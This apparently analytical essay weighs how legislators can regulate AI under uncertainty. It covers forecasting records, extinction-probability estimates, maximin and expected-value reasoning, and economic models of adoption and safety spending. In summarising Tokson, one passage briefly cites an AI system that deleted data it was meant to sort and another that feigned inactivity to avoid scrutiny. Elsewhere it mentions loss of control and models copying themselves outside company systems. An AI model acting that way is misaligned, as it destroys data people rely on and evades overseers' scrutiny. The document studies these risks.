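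*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the time horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieved on the company's own work, and 41 times as long for Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted scores on a different index into time horizons and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but only very large errors would close the gap. Benchmarks are probably a better guide to dangers that resemble their tasks, such as attacks on software flaws, where an attacker can check automatically whether an attack works.

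### How forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Several came from LEAP, a panel that regularly collects numerical forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd is on the panel and included some of his own forecasts.

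| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
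| Work tasks done with AI help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date was about 28 years too late for an event that was less than two years away. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

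Forecasters were more accurate about AI's economic effects. Most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Most of the misses on capability probably come from one large mistake about the speed of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on nearly every capability question. This is a good reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously, but it does not show that today's forecasts are also too low.

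A forecast given as a range can hold up better than its author expects. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. But the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

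### From capability to harm

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave out most of what determines harm. Suppose a legislature wants to know the chance that someone will use AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack by 2030:

P(attack) = P(capable model) × P(attack, given a capable model)

If new test results raise the first factor from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second stays the same, the chance of an attack doubles. It rises from 0.04% to 0.08% if the second factor is 0.001, and from 4% to 8% if the second factor is 0.1. The doubling is worth knowing about, but the test results don't help the legislature determine whether the risk is now 0.08% or 8%. The second factor depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether they can get materials and laboratory skills, and how well safeguards and police work. Faster progress may raise it too, by leaving less time to prepare,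 but a benchmark cannot measure by how much.

The same problem arises with an intelligence explosion. In November, METR assessed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treated this as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

AI progress can accelerate itself only if better models do more of the research, that work speeds up research as a whole, and the research produces still better models. Davidson became much more confident that better models add to research labour. He became only slightly more confident that extra labour would keep speeding up research, since researchers also need computing power for experiments and may run short of it. Someone certain of an intelligence explosion would still have to estimate the chance that people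 could control the resulting systems.

### Three ways to estimate the chance of extinction

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but reply that governments have to prioritise among risks and, for example, don't worry much about an alien invasion. They consider three possible sources of a credible probability of extinction from AI (past frequencies, theory and expert judgement) and conclude that none can provide one.

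Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident well from past frequencies, because they have records of millions of similar drivers. Humanity has never gone extinct, so a forecaster estimating that risk has to use some other record, such as that of other animal species, dangerous technologies or wars. Each would give a different answer, and no fact about AI shows which comparison is right.

Theory can sometimes provide a probability when there is no record of past events. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and work out the energy of a collision. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system would come to kill everyone.

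The remaining source of probabilities is expert judgement, and the experts disagree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They disagreed even though they had months to exchange arguments. Superforecasters have better records on ordinary political questions, but they underestimated recent AI progress by more than the AI experts did, so it is hard to say which group deserves more trust.

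Track records are also nearly useless for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that result would be 37% if the first forecaster were right and 90% if the second were. The evidence therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Forecasts of extinction can't be usefully tested even once, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

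This is a strong argument against treating a figure such as 3% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because a forecaster who is confident that the chance is below one in a million has no better record, theory or expertise to rely on. A government that declines to use a number will still act as though the danger were large or small. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by preferring policies that would be useful at any level of risk.

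The argument is much weaker against forecasts of capability over the next year or two, because forecasters have past data to work from and soon find out whether they were right.

### Multiplying the steps

The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that the steps in an extinction caused by AI have precedents, even though the whole sequence does not. Someone must develop AI more capable than people in general, the AI must fail to share human goals, and humanity must then die out. Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each step from past cases and multiplying the results.

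For the first step, Tokson points to the rapid growth of AI capabilities and to games such as chess and Go, where AI already outperforms people. Evidence for the second step includes an AI system that deleted data it was supposed to sort quickly, and another that pretended to be inactive to avoid scrutiny. Companies and employees also often fail to pursue the goals of those they work for. For the third step, Tokson notes that other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

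Tokson also cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. This appears to be the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least that chance, depending on how the question was worded. Tokson also argues for choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which would not require a probability.

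The precedents show that each step is possible, but they are much less helpful in showing how likely it is, because a list of misbehaving AI systems leaves out the systems that worked as intended. The extinction figures can be turned into a probability. A common estimate of the historical rate is one extinction a year per million species. At 100 to 1,000 times that rate, a typical species has roughly a 1% to 10% chance of dying out within a century. But most species are not direct rivals of humans, and humans have deliberately protected some of them, so a forecaster could defend a much higher figure for people facing a hostile AI. A forecaster could also defend a lower one, because people can organise and fight back.

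The table shows how far such choices affect the answer. The numbers are illustrative, and each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Low | Point estimate | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AI more capable than people | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| It does not share human goals | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Humanity dies out as a result | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
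| All three | 0.01% | 1.5% | 27% | 2,700 |

The point estimates give 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5%, but the low estimates give 0.01% and the high ones 27%. It would be hard to call any of the inputs unreasonable on the evidence Tokson offers. Multiplying them compounds their uncertainty, so the result is much more uncertain than any of the three inputs.

Better evidence about AI progress would narrow the range only a little. If a forecaster knew that the first probability was exactly 0.9, the answer would still range from 0.045% to 27%, a factor of 600. Knowing that the third was exactly 0.1 would narrow the range more, to between 0.1% and 5.4%. METR's measurements mainly inform the first probability, for which forecasters already have the most evidence.

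The ends of the range are unlikely if the three inputs vary independently, since all three would have to be low or high together. If every value between the low and high figures for a step is equally likely, the average result is 4.6%. If instead each doubling within the range is equally likely, so that a value between 0.01 and 0.02 is as probable as one between 0.1 and 0.2, the average falls to 1.3%. The median is then 0.5%, and the result lies between about 0.05% and 5% nine times in ten. Forecasters cannot determine from observation which assumption to use, and the choice changes the average by a factor of more than three.

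*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay by Bates, applied this kind of analysis to catastrophe from out-of-control AI and reached a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates stressed that averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude, because a few very high results can pull the average far above the typical one. This matters for policy because the median describes a typical scenario, but someone making a single bet on whether the catastrophe will happen should use the average, which accounts for the very high results.

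The three steps also describe only one route to extinction. A complete estimate would add others, such as people using AI to create a pandemic. A forecaster can lower the estimate without learning anything new about AI by splitting the route into many small steps and assigning each a probability somewhat below one.

### What a legislator can take from the range

A legislator should not treat 1.5% as the best available estimate just because it lies between 0.01% and 27%. The range is also too wide for an official, or anyone else, to know whether AI is more likely than an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, or whether a new law has cut the risk from 1.5% to 1.2%.

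Legislators can still use the range to judge a particular measure by working out, from its cost, how high the chance of extinction must be to justify it. Suppose a rule would be worth adopting if that chance were above 0.005%. Every value in the range is higher, so legislators who accept the range can support the rule without agreeing on a number. If another rule would be worth adopting only above 10%, its supporters need to explain why they choose inputs near the top of their ranges. The input ranges are judgements, so an opponent who thinks 0.01 is too high a minimum for the last step can reasonably reject the result.

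Legislators can also ask forecasters narrower questions, such as how likely it is that within 18 months a public model will pass a specified test of weapons knowledge, or that a developer will report a model copying itself outside the company's systems. Both questions would have clear answers by then, so legislators could see which forecasters had done well before relying on them again.

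## Choosing the option with the best worst case

Legislators who cannot agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still compare how badly each policy might turn out. Maximin tells them to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in 1950, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set it out formally. A decision maker lists the options and the possible states of the world, and gives each option a value in each state. If one option does at least as well as another in every state and better in at least one, the decision maker discards the inferior option. Maximin then selects from the remaining options:

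choose the option c with the highest value of min w(c, s)

Here w(c, s) is the value of option c in state s, and "min" means the lowest value across all states. The formula contains no probabilities.

### Early rules or waiting

Suppose a legislature can either adopt early rules for frontier models or wait for evidence, and AI will turn out to be either modest or dangerous. The values are illustrative.

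| Policy | AI stays modest | AI becomes dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rules | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Waiting | 100 | −1000 | −1000 | 1,020 |

If AI capabilities stay modest, early rules leave the country 20 worse off. If AI becomes dangerous, the rules prevent a disaster but not all harm. A legislature using maximin adopts the rules because a loss of 20 is better than the loss of 1,000 that the disaster would cause.

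The statistician Leonard Savage thought maximin too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much less it is worth than the best option in the same state. If AI stays modest, early rules have a regret of 100 − 80, or 20. If AI becomes dangerous, waiting has a regret of 20 − (−1000), or 1,020. Minimax regret therefore also selects early rules.

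The two methods can disagree when the danger is milder. If waiting yielded 10 instead of −1000 in the dangerous state, maximin would still favour early rules, since 20 is more than 10. But the largest regret would be 10 from waiting and 20 from early rules, so minimax regret would favour waiting. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Legislators who had a probability for the dangerous state could compare expected values instead. With the original numbers, early rules have the higher expected value once that probability exceeds about 1.9%.

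### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of maximin in 2006. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes his example, in which you choose between option A, where you either receive $100 or are shot, and option B, where you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B looks like the sensible choice if you have no idea of the odds, but you might well prefer A if you knew it would almost certainly pay $100.

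Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic. Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

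Gardiner argued that climate change plausibly meets the conditions, because its harms are hard to predict and may be catastrophic, while the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures what people ordinarily mean by precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that cannot be ranked from weak to strong. The paper may be right about the word's ordinary meaning, but a legislature needs a good reason to act in one kind of case. Gardiner's conditions could provide that reason even if people take other precautions for other reasons.

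### Sunstein's qualified defence

Sunstein attacked strong versions of precaution in *The Paralyzing Principle* but later defended maximin for some catastrophes. In *Maximin* (2020), he still considers it a bad rule for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive when regulators cannot assign probabilities and avoiding the worst case does not cost too much.

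According to the 2024 essay, regulators deciding whether to follow maximin should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin favours a ban because it rules out the $10 million loss. But a country can easily absorb that loss, so regulators would have good reason to ignore maximin and allow the technology. They can make this judgement without probabilities, as long as they know roughly how much better or worse the outcomes are.

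Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and choosing the safer option does not bring very large losses. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when an unknown chance of real catastrophe makes it unwise to wait and learn. He accepts that people may then take too many precautions ("well, so be it"). He also tells regulators to consider the best cases, since a new technology may offer what he calls miracles.

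### Tokson's argument for regulating AI

Tokson applies maximin to AI. The argument has four premises:

1. When a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome.
2. Nobody can precisely quantify the future risks of AI.
3. AI poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe.
4. Regulating AI now would reduce that risk more than waiting would.

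Tokson concludes that governments should regulate AI now, and describes California's vetoed SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

The third premise relies on surveys of experts, and Tokson probably overstates the main one by reporting a majority. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. But the premise requires only a more than trivial risk, not a majority who believe in it, and a risk that so many researchers take seriously is hard to dismiss as trivial.

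The first premise is more doubtful. Tokson writes that maximin can maximise welfare in these situations, but maximin does not count the welfare people lose in any case except the worst. Tokson also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it impedes probably outweigh AI's harms. This concession is sensible, but it requires weighing gains against losses, which maximin does not do.

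The conclusion also does not follow from the fourth premise, because a rule can make a disaster much less likely without making the worst outcome any better. Suppose compulsory testing would catch nine out of ten models that could help someone start a pandemic. The worst case would still be a pandemic, because the tenth model might get through, so under maximin, stopping the other nine would not count in the rule's favor. The table avoids this problem only because it is based on the assumption that early rules always prevent the disaster. Legislators need some idea of probability to recognize the benefit of a rule that only reduces the risk.

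### When early rules might cause the disaster

Early rules might also lead to a disaster. Suppose one country adopts strict rules, its careful developers slow down, and a less careful developer elsewhere takes the lead and loses control of its system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes a related objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

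The table below adds this as a third state, assuming that if the legislature had waited, the careful developers would have kept the lead and all would have gone well.

| Policy | AI stays modest | AI becomes dangerous | Early rules backfire | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rules | 80 | 20 | −1000 | −1000 | 1,100 |
| Waiting | 100 | −1000 | 100 | −1000 | 1,020 |

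Both policies now have a worst outcome of −1000, so maximin no longer favours either. One way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst outcomes, which are 20 for early rules and 100 for waiting. This comparison favours waiting, as does minimax regret.

But this result is fragile. Suppose waiting would yield 0 instead of 100 in the third state, because the careful developers would also do some harm. Both methods would then select early rules, because the largest regret from early rules falls to 1,000 and their second-worst outcome of 20 is now better than the 0 from waiting. Whether a legislature should regulate would depend on whether the payoff from waiting in the third state, which nobody can measure, is above or below 20. Maximin would select early rules if the backfire were worth −999 and waiting if it were worth −1,001.

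Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen action can vary greatly with the states a decision maker lists. People who support early rules therefore need to show that a backfire is unrealistic, or design rules that make it so. A duty to test models and report the results slows careful developers much less than a halt to training, so they are less likely to lose the lead. An agreement that also binds the rival would help more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that countries might accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest if they expected the harm from losing control of it to exceed what they could gain from geopolitical supremacy. It also notes that the lack of ways to verify AI agreements could make a mutual moratorium impractical.

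### Does AI meet the conditions?

Gardiner's requirement that there be no reliable probabilities fits extinction fairly well, since defensible estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of thousands. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) objects, much as Ramsey did, that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. People may say nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work, so they must consider the chance negligible.

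Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know how dangerous the cars are.

Still, Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators may be able to put a risk between 1% and 5%, and maximin would ignore that information. Complete uncertainty also describes some AI questions poorly. Forecasters can say a good deal about which software tasks next year's models will complete, so a legislature dealing with AI attacks on software has better evidence than one dealing with extinction.

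It is harder to argue that people would give up little by regulating AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus that it threatens human survival. The benefits are not certain, because they depend on future systems, but few people would be indifferent to losing better medical treatment.

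Gardiner might answer that the loss only has to be small compared with the catastrophe, as he argued about the cost of stabilising emissions. In the original table, choosing early rules means giving up 20 to avoid a loss of 1,020. But Sunstein points out that following maximin on climate change would probably raise energy prices sharply and increase unemployment and poverty, and that people care a great deal about these effects. A precaution that gives up almost nothing can be justified without a special theory.

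The answer for AI therefore depends on the rule. Requiring a company to report its test results sacrifices very little, but the company can report a dangerous result and still release the model. A worldwide halt to training more capable models might prevent some of the worst outcomes, but it could also delay medicines and other benefits for years. Rules that might prevent the worst outcome tend to fail the condition that little is sacrificed, while weaker rules tend to meet it. Narrow restrictions come closest to avoiding this problem. If a developer stops its public model from giving detailed instructions for growing dangerous viruses, most users lose nothing, and one route to a pandemic becomes harder.

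Extinction or a pandemic that kills millions easily counts as an outcome that people can hardly accept. A biased program for sorting CVs does not, however much it deserves regulation, so maximin offers no support for most of the EU's high-risk duties. Rawls also meant maximin for people who can be sure of an acceptable minimum, and choosing early rules does not guarantee one if those rules could themselves lead to catastrophe.

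### Improbable and imaginary disasters

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi objected to Rawls's use of maximin because the rule ignores probability, which he argued would lead to absurd decisions. Suppose you live in New York and have a choice between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so under maximin you would take the dull job, however unlikely a crash was.

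Gardiner's conditions exclude this case because airlines have good accident statistics and the better job matters a great deal to you. Sunstein makes a similar reply to economists who say that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Their examples usually state the probabilities, but he defends maximin only when nobody knows them.

This doesn't fully answer Harsanyi. A legislator may have no numerical probabilities and still have good reason to think one disaster much more likely than another. In the three-state table, suppose most informed people consider dangerous AI far more likely than a backfire from early rules. That is an excellent reason to prefer the rules, but maximin treats the two disasters as equal.

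Unless maximin is limited to certain outcomes, anyone who can imagine a disaster can dictate policy. One person warns that AI might kill everyone, and another answers that only advanced AI could stop an undiscovered asteroid. Sunstein describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms with up to a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on eliminating the first catastrophe and have nothing left to prevent the harms that are almost certain to happen.

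The usual reply to objections about far-fetched worst cases is that only realistic outcomes count. Hopster writes that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. But people still have to decide what is realistic, and Dominitz and Manski note that telling a decision maker to consider a realistic set of states only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic". Sunstein argues that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a judgement about its probability.

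So maximin does rely on a rough idea of probability. It is still workable, because it is much easier to agree that a risk is more than trivial than to agree whether it is 1% or 10%. However, a disaster just above the cut-off for "trivial" can determine the whole decision, while an equally bad one just below it is ignored.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns against setting the cut-off by what people find easy to imagine. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. That is a good reason not to dismiss loss of control over AI as science fiction, but many things that are hard to imagine never happen. A better test would be whether someone can describe how the disaster would happen and point to evidence for some of the steps. AI help with a biological weapon passes this test, since several developers could not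 rule it out for models they released in 2025. So does the possibility that strict rules in one country would let a less careful developer take the lead, because DeepSeek has shown how quickly a foreign competitor can catch up.

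## Weighing the expected costs and benefits of early rules

Maximin ignores probabilities, even when legislators have a rough idea of them. Legislators can instead multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each policy and choose the policy with the highest total. Governments decide on road safety and flood defences in much the same way. If early AI rules pass this test, their supporters don't need a precautionary principle to justify them.

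### The break-even probability

In the two-state table used to illustrate maximin, early rules were worth 80 if AI stayed modest and 20 if it became dangerous. Waiting was worth 100 or −1000. If p is the probability that AI becomes dangerous, the expected values are:

early rules: 80(1 − p) + 20p = 80 − 60p

waiting: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p

The two expected values are equal when 1040p = 20, where p is the probability of danger, so the break-even probability is 20/1040, or about 1.9%. Early rules have the higher expected value at any probability above that, whether a legislator puts the chance at 5% or 30%.

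Real rules may prevent only some of the harm. If they cost C in either state and prevent a share f of a harm H, then:

break-even p = C / (f × H)

In the original table, C is 20, H is 1040, and f is 1. The break-even probability rises quickly as the rules become more expensive or less effective.

| Cost of the rules | Prevent all the harm | Prevent half | Prevent a tenth | Prevent a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
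| 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 19% | Never worthwhile |
| 100 | 9.6% | 19% | 96% | Never worthwhile |

A cheap rule that prevents a tenth of the harm is easier to justify than an expensive one that prevents half. Even if the danger is certain, a rule that seldom works may not be worth its cost, yet supporters of early rules often argue mostly that the danger is likely.

The cost of a rule includes the tests and paperwork it requires, as well as any useful work that companies cut back on because they don't know what the law will require. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

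Expected value is also better suited than maximin to the possibility that early rules backfire. Let q be the probability of the third state from the earlier example, in which strict rules let a careless foreign developer take the lead. The break-even probability of danger is then (20 + 1080q)/1040. If q is 1%, the break-even probability rises from 1.9% to about 3%, whereas under maximin the same small chance of backfire could reverse the decision.

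*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses similar reasoning to reconcile mild versions of the two principles. Regulators compare the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology with the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. They block the technology if the ratio of the first cost to the second is low enough, allow it if the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor if it falls in between. The cut-offs depend on how well current science can distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI. If it cannot distinguish them at all, waiting is no longer an option, and regulators choose the decision with the lower expected cost, as in the break-even calculation.

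### How fast to adopt a risky technology

A legislature can also let companies use AI in some industries before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. In the version they use for their numerical example, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

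Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O measure the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The brackets contain the loss to a stuck sector, which gives up the old technology's future output and suffers damage of δ times the new technology's output. ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

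Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology then can't switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. In both cases, no more than about one sector in twenty should have switched after 20 years.

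In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Second, the discount rate is 4%, so when growth rises from 2.6% to 3.8%, the gap between the two shrinks from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, and permanent damage counts seven times as much. A short delay also loses relatively little of the benefit, because so much of it lies far in the future. The model only works if growth stays below the discount rate, so it cannot describe an economy that grows by 10% a year forever because of AI.

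The result also depends on the damage being large and irreversible. If every sector could switch back, the right side of the condition would be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better. If damage were smaller than the technology's output, faster growth would speed up adoption. If the disaster would arrive after five years on average instead of 20, full adoption in the slower-growth case would take about 21 years, roughly half as long, because a few years without a disaster would be much stronger evidence of safety. This assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses AI.

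In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The two economists suggest taxing its use by sector, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They see their results as support for the EU's approach of regulating high-risk uses, but acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. The model is about where people use AI, so it offers much less support for rules on training frontier models, which might cause harm before any sector has adopted them.

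### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simpler model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by g a year but brings a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as:

δ × v < g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI raises growth to 10%, the break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, so people should not use AI at all if the risk is 2%.

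If using AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should use it, but for how long depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years. They become 55 times richer if they survive, but accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

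The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. By Jones's figures, an average American's well-being at a coefficient of 2 is 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7, so even infinite wealth could raise it by only a sixth. Poorer people have more to gain, so a single national figure for acceptable risk hides differences between people. Someone with half the average consumption should accept a risk of up to 4% a year, while someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

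In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, assuming 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years without AI.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
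| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For anyone with a coefficient of 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than unlimited wealth. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so people can weigh them directly against the chance of dying. If people discount the future much less, then with infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does not extend life but rises to 91% if it doubles lifespans.

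The model compares adopting AI at a given risk with never adopting it, so these figures don't mean that a government should allow AI whenever the risk is below the cut-off. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until people can make AI safer. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

### How much to spend on safety

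Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual output per person of $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

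If s is the share of output that society should spend on safety, then:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1%. Cautious values are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years' consumption for the value of life. Multiplying these values implies that society should spend about 1.8% of output to reduce the risk.

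Jones's main estimate is much higher, at 15.8% of output every year for a decade, or more than $13,000 per American per year. It assumes that the risk of extinction is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. Even a decade of spending at that level would only reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In 33.1% of runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, where the risk is 1%, the first dollar spent brings roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1%, that dollar would bring only about 30 cents' worth.

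These results count only people alive today, so they don't depend on valuing future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Economists have decades of evidence on what people pay to avoid ordinary deaths, but the weakest input in Jones's model is effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of AI safety research reduces extinction risk.

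### Catastrophes with fat tails

Averages can mislead when very rare outcomes are bad enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If each loss were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would be about 1.1. A probability distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme outcomes falls relatively slowly.

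Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails come from limited knowledge. Even if economic growth follows a bell curve, people must estimate the curve's width from limited data. They have to allow for the chance that it is much wider than it looks, which raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. More data improve estimates of common outcomes, but disasters are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency well. In Weitzman's model, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption then becomes infinite, because as conditions worsen, the value of extra consumption rises faster than the probability of those conditions falls. He called this the "dismal theorem" and described it as a generalised precautionary principle.

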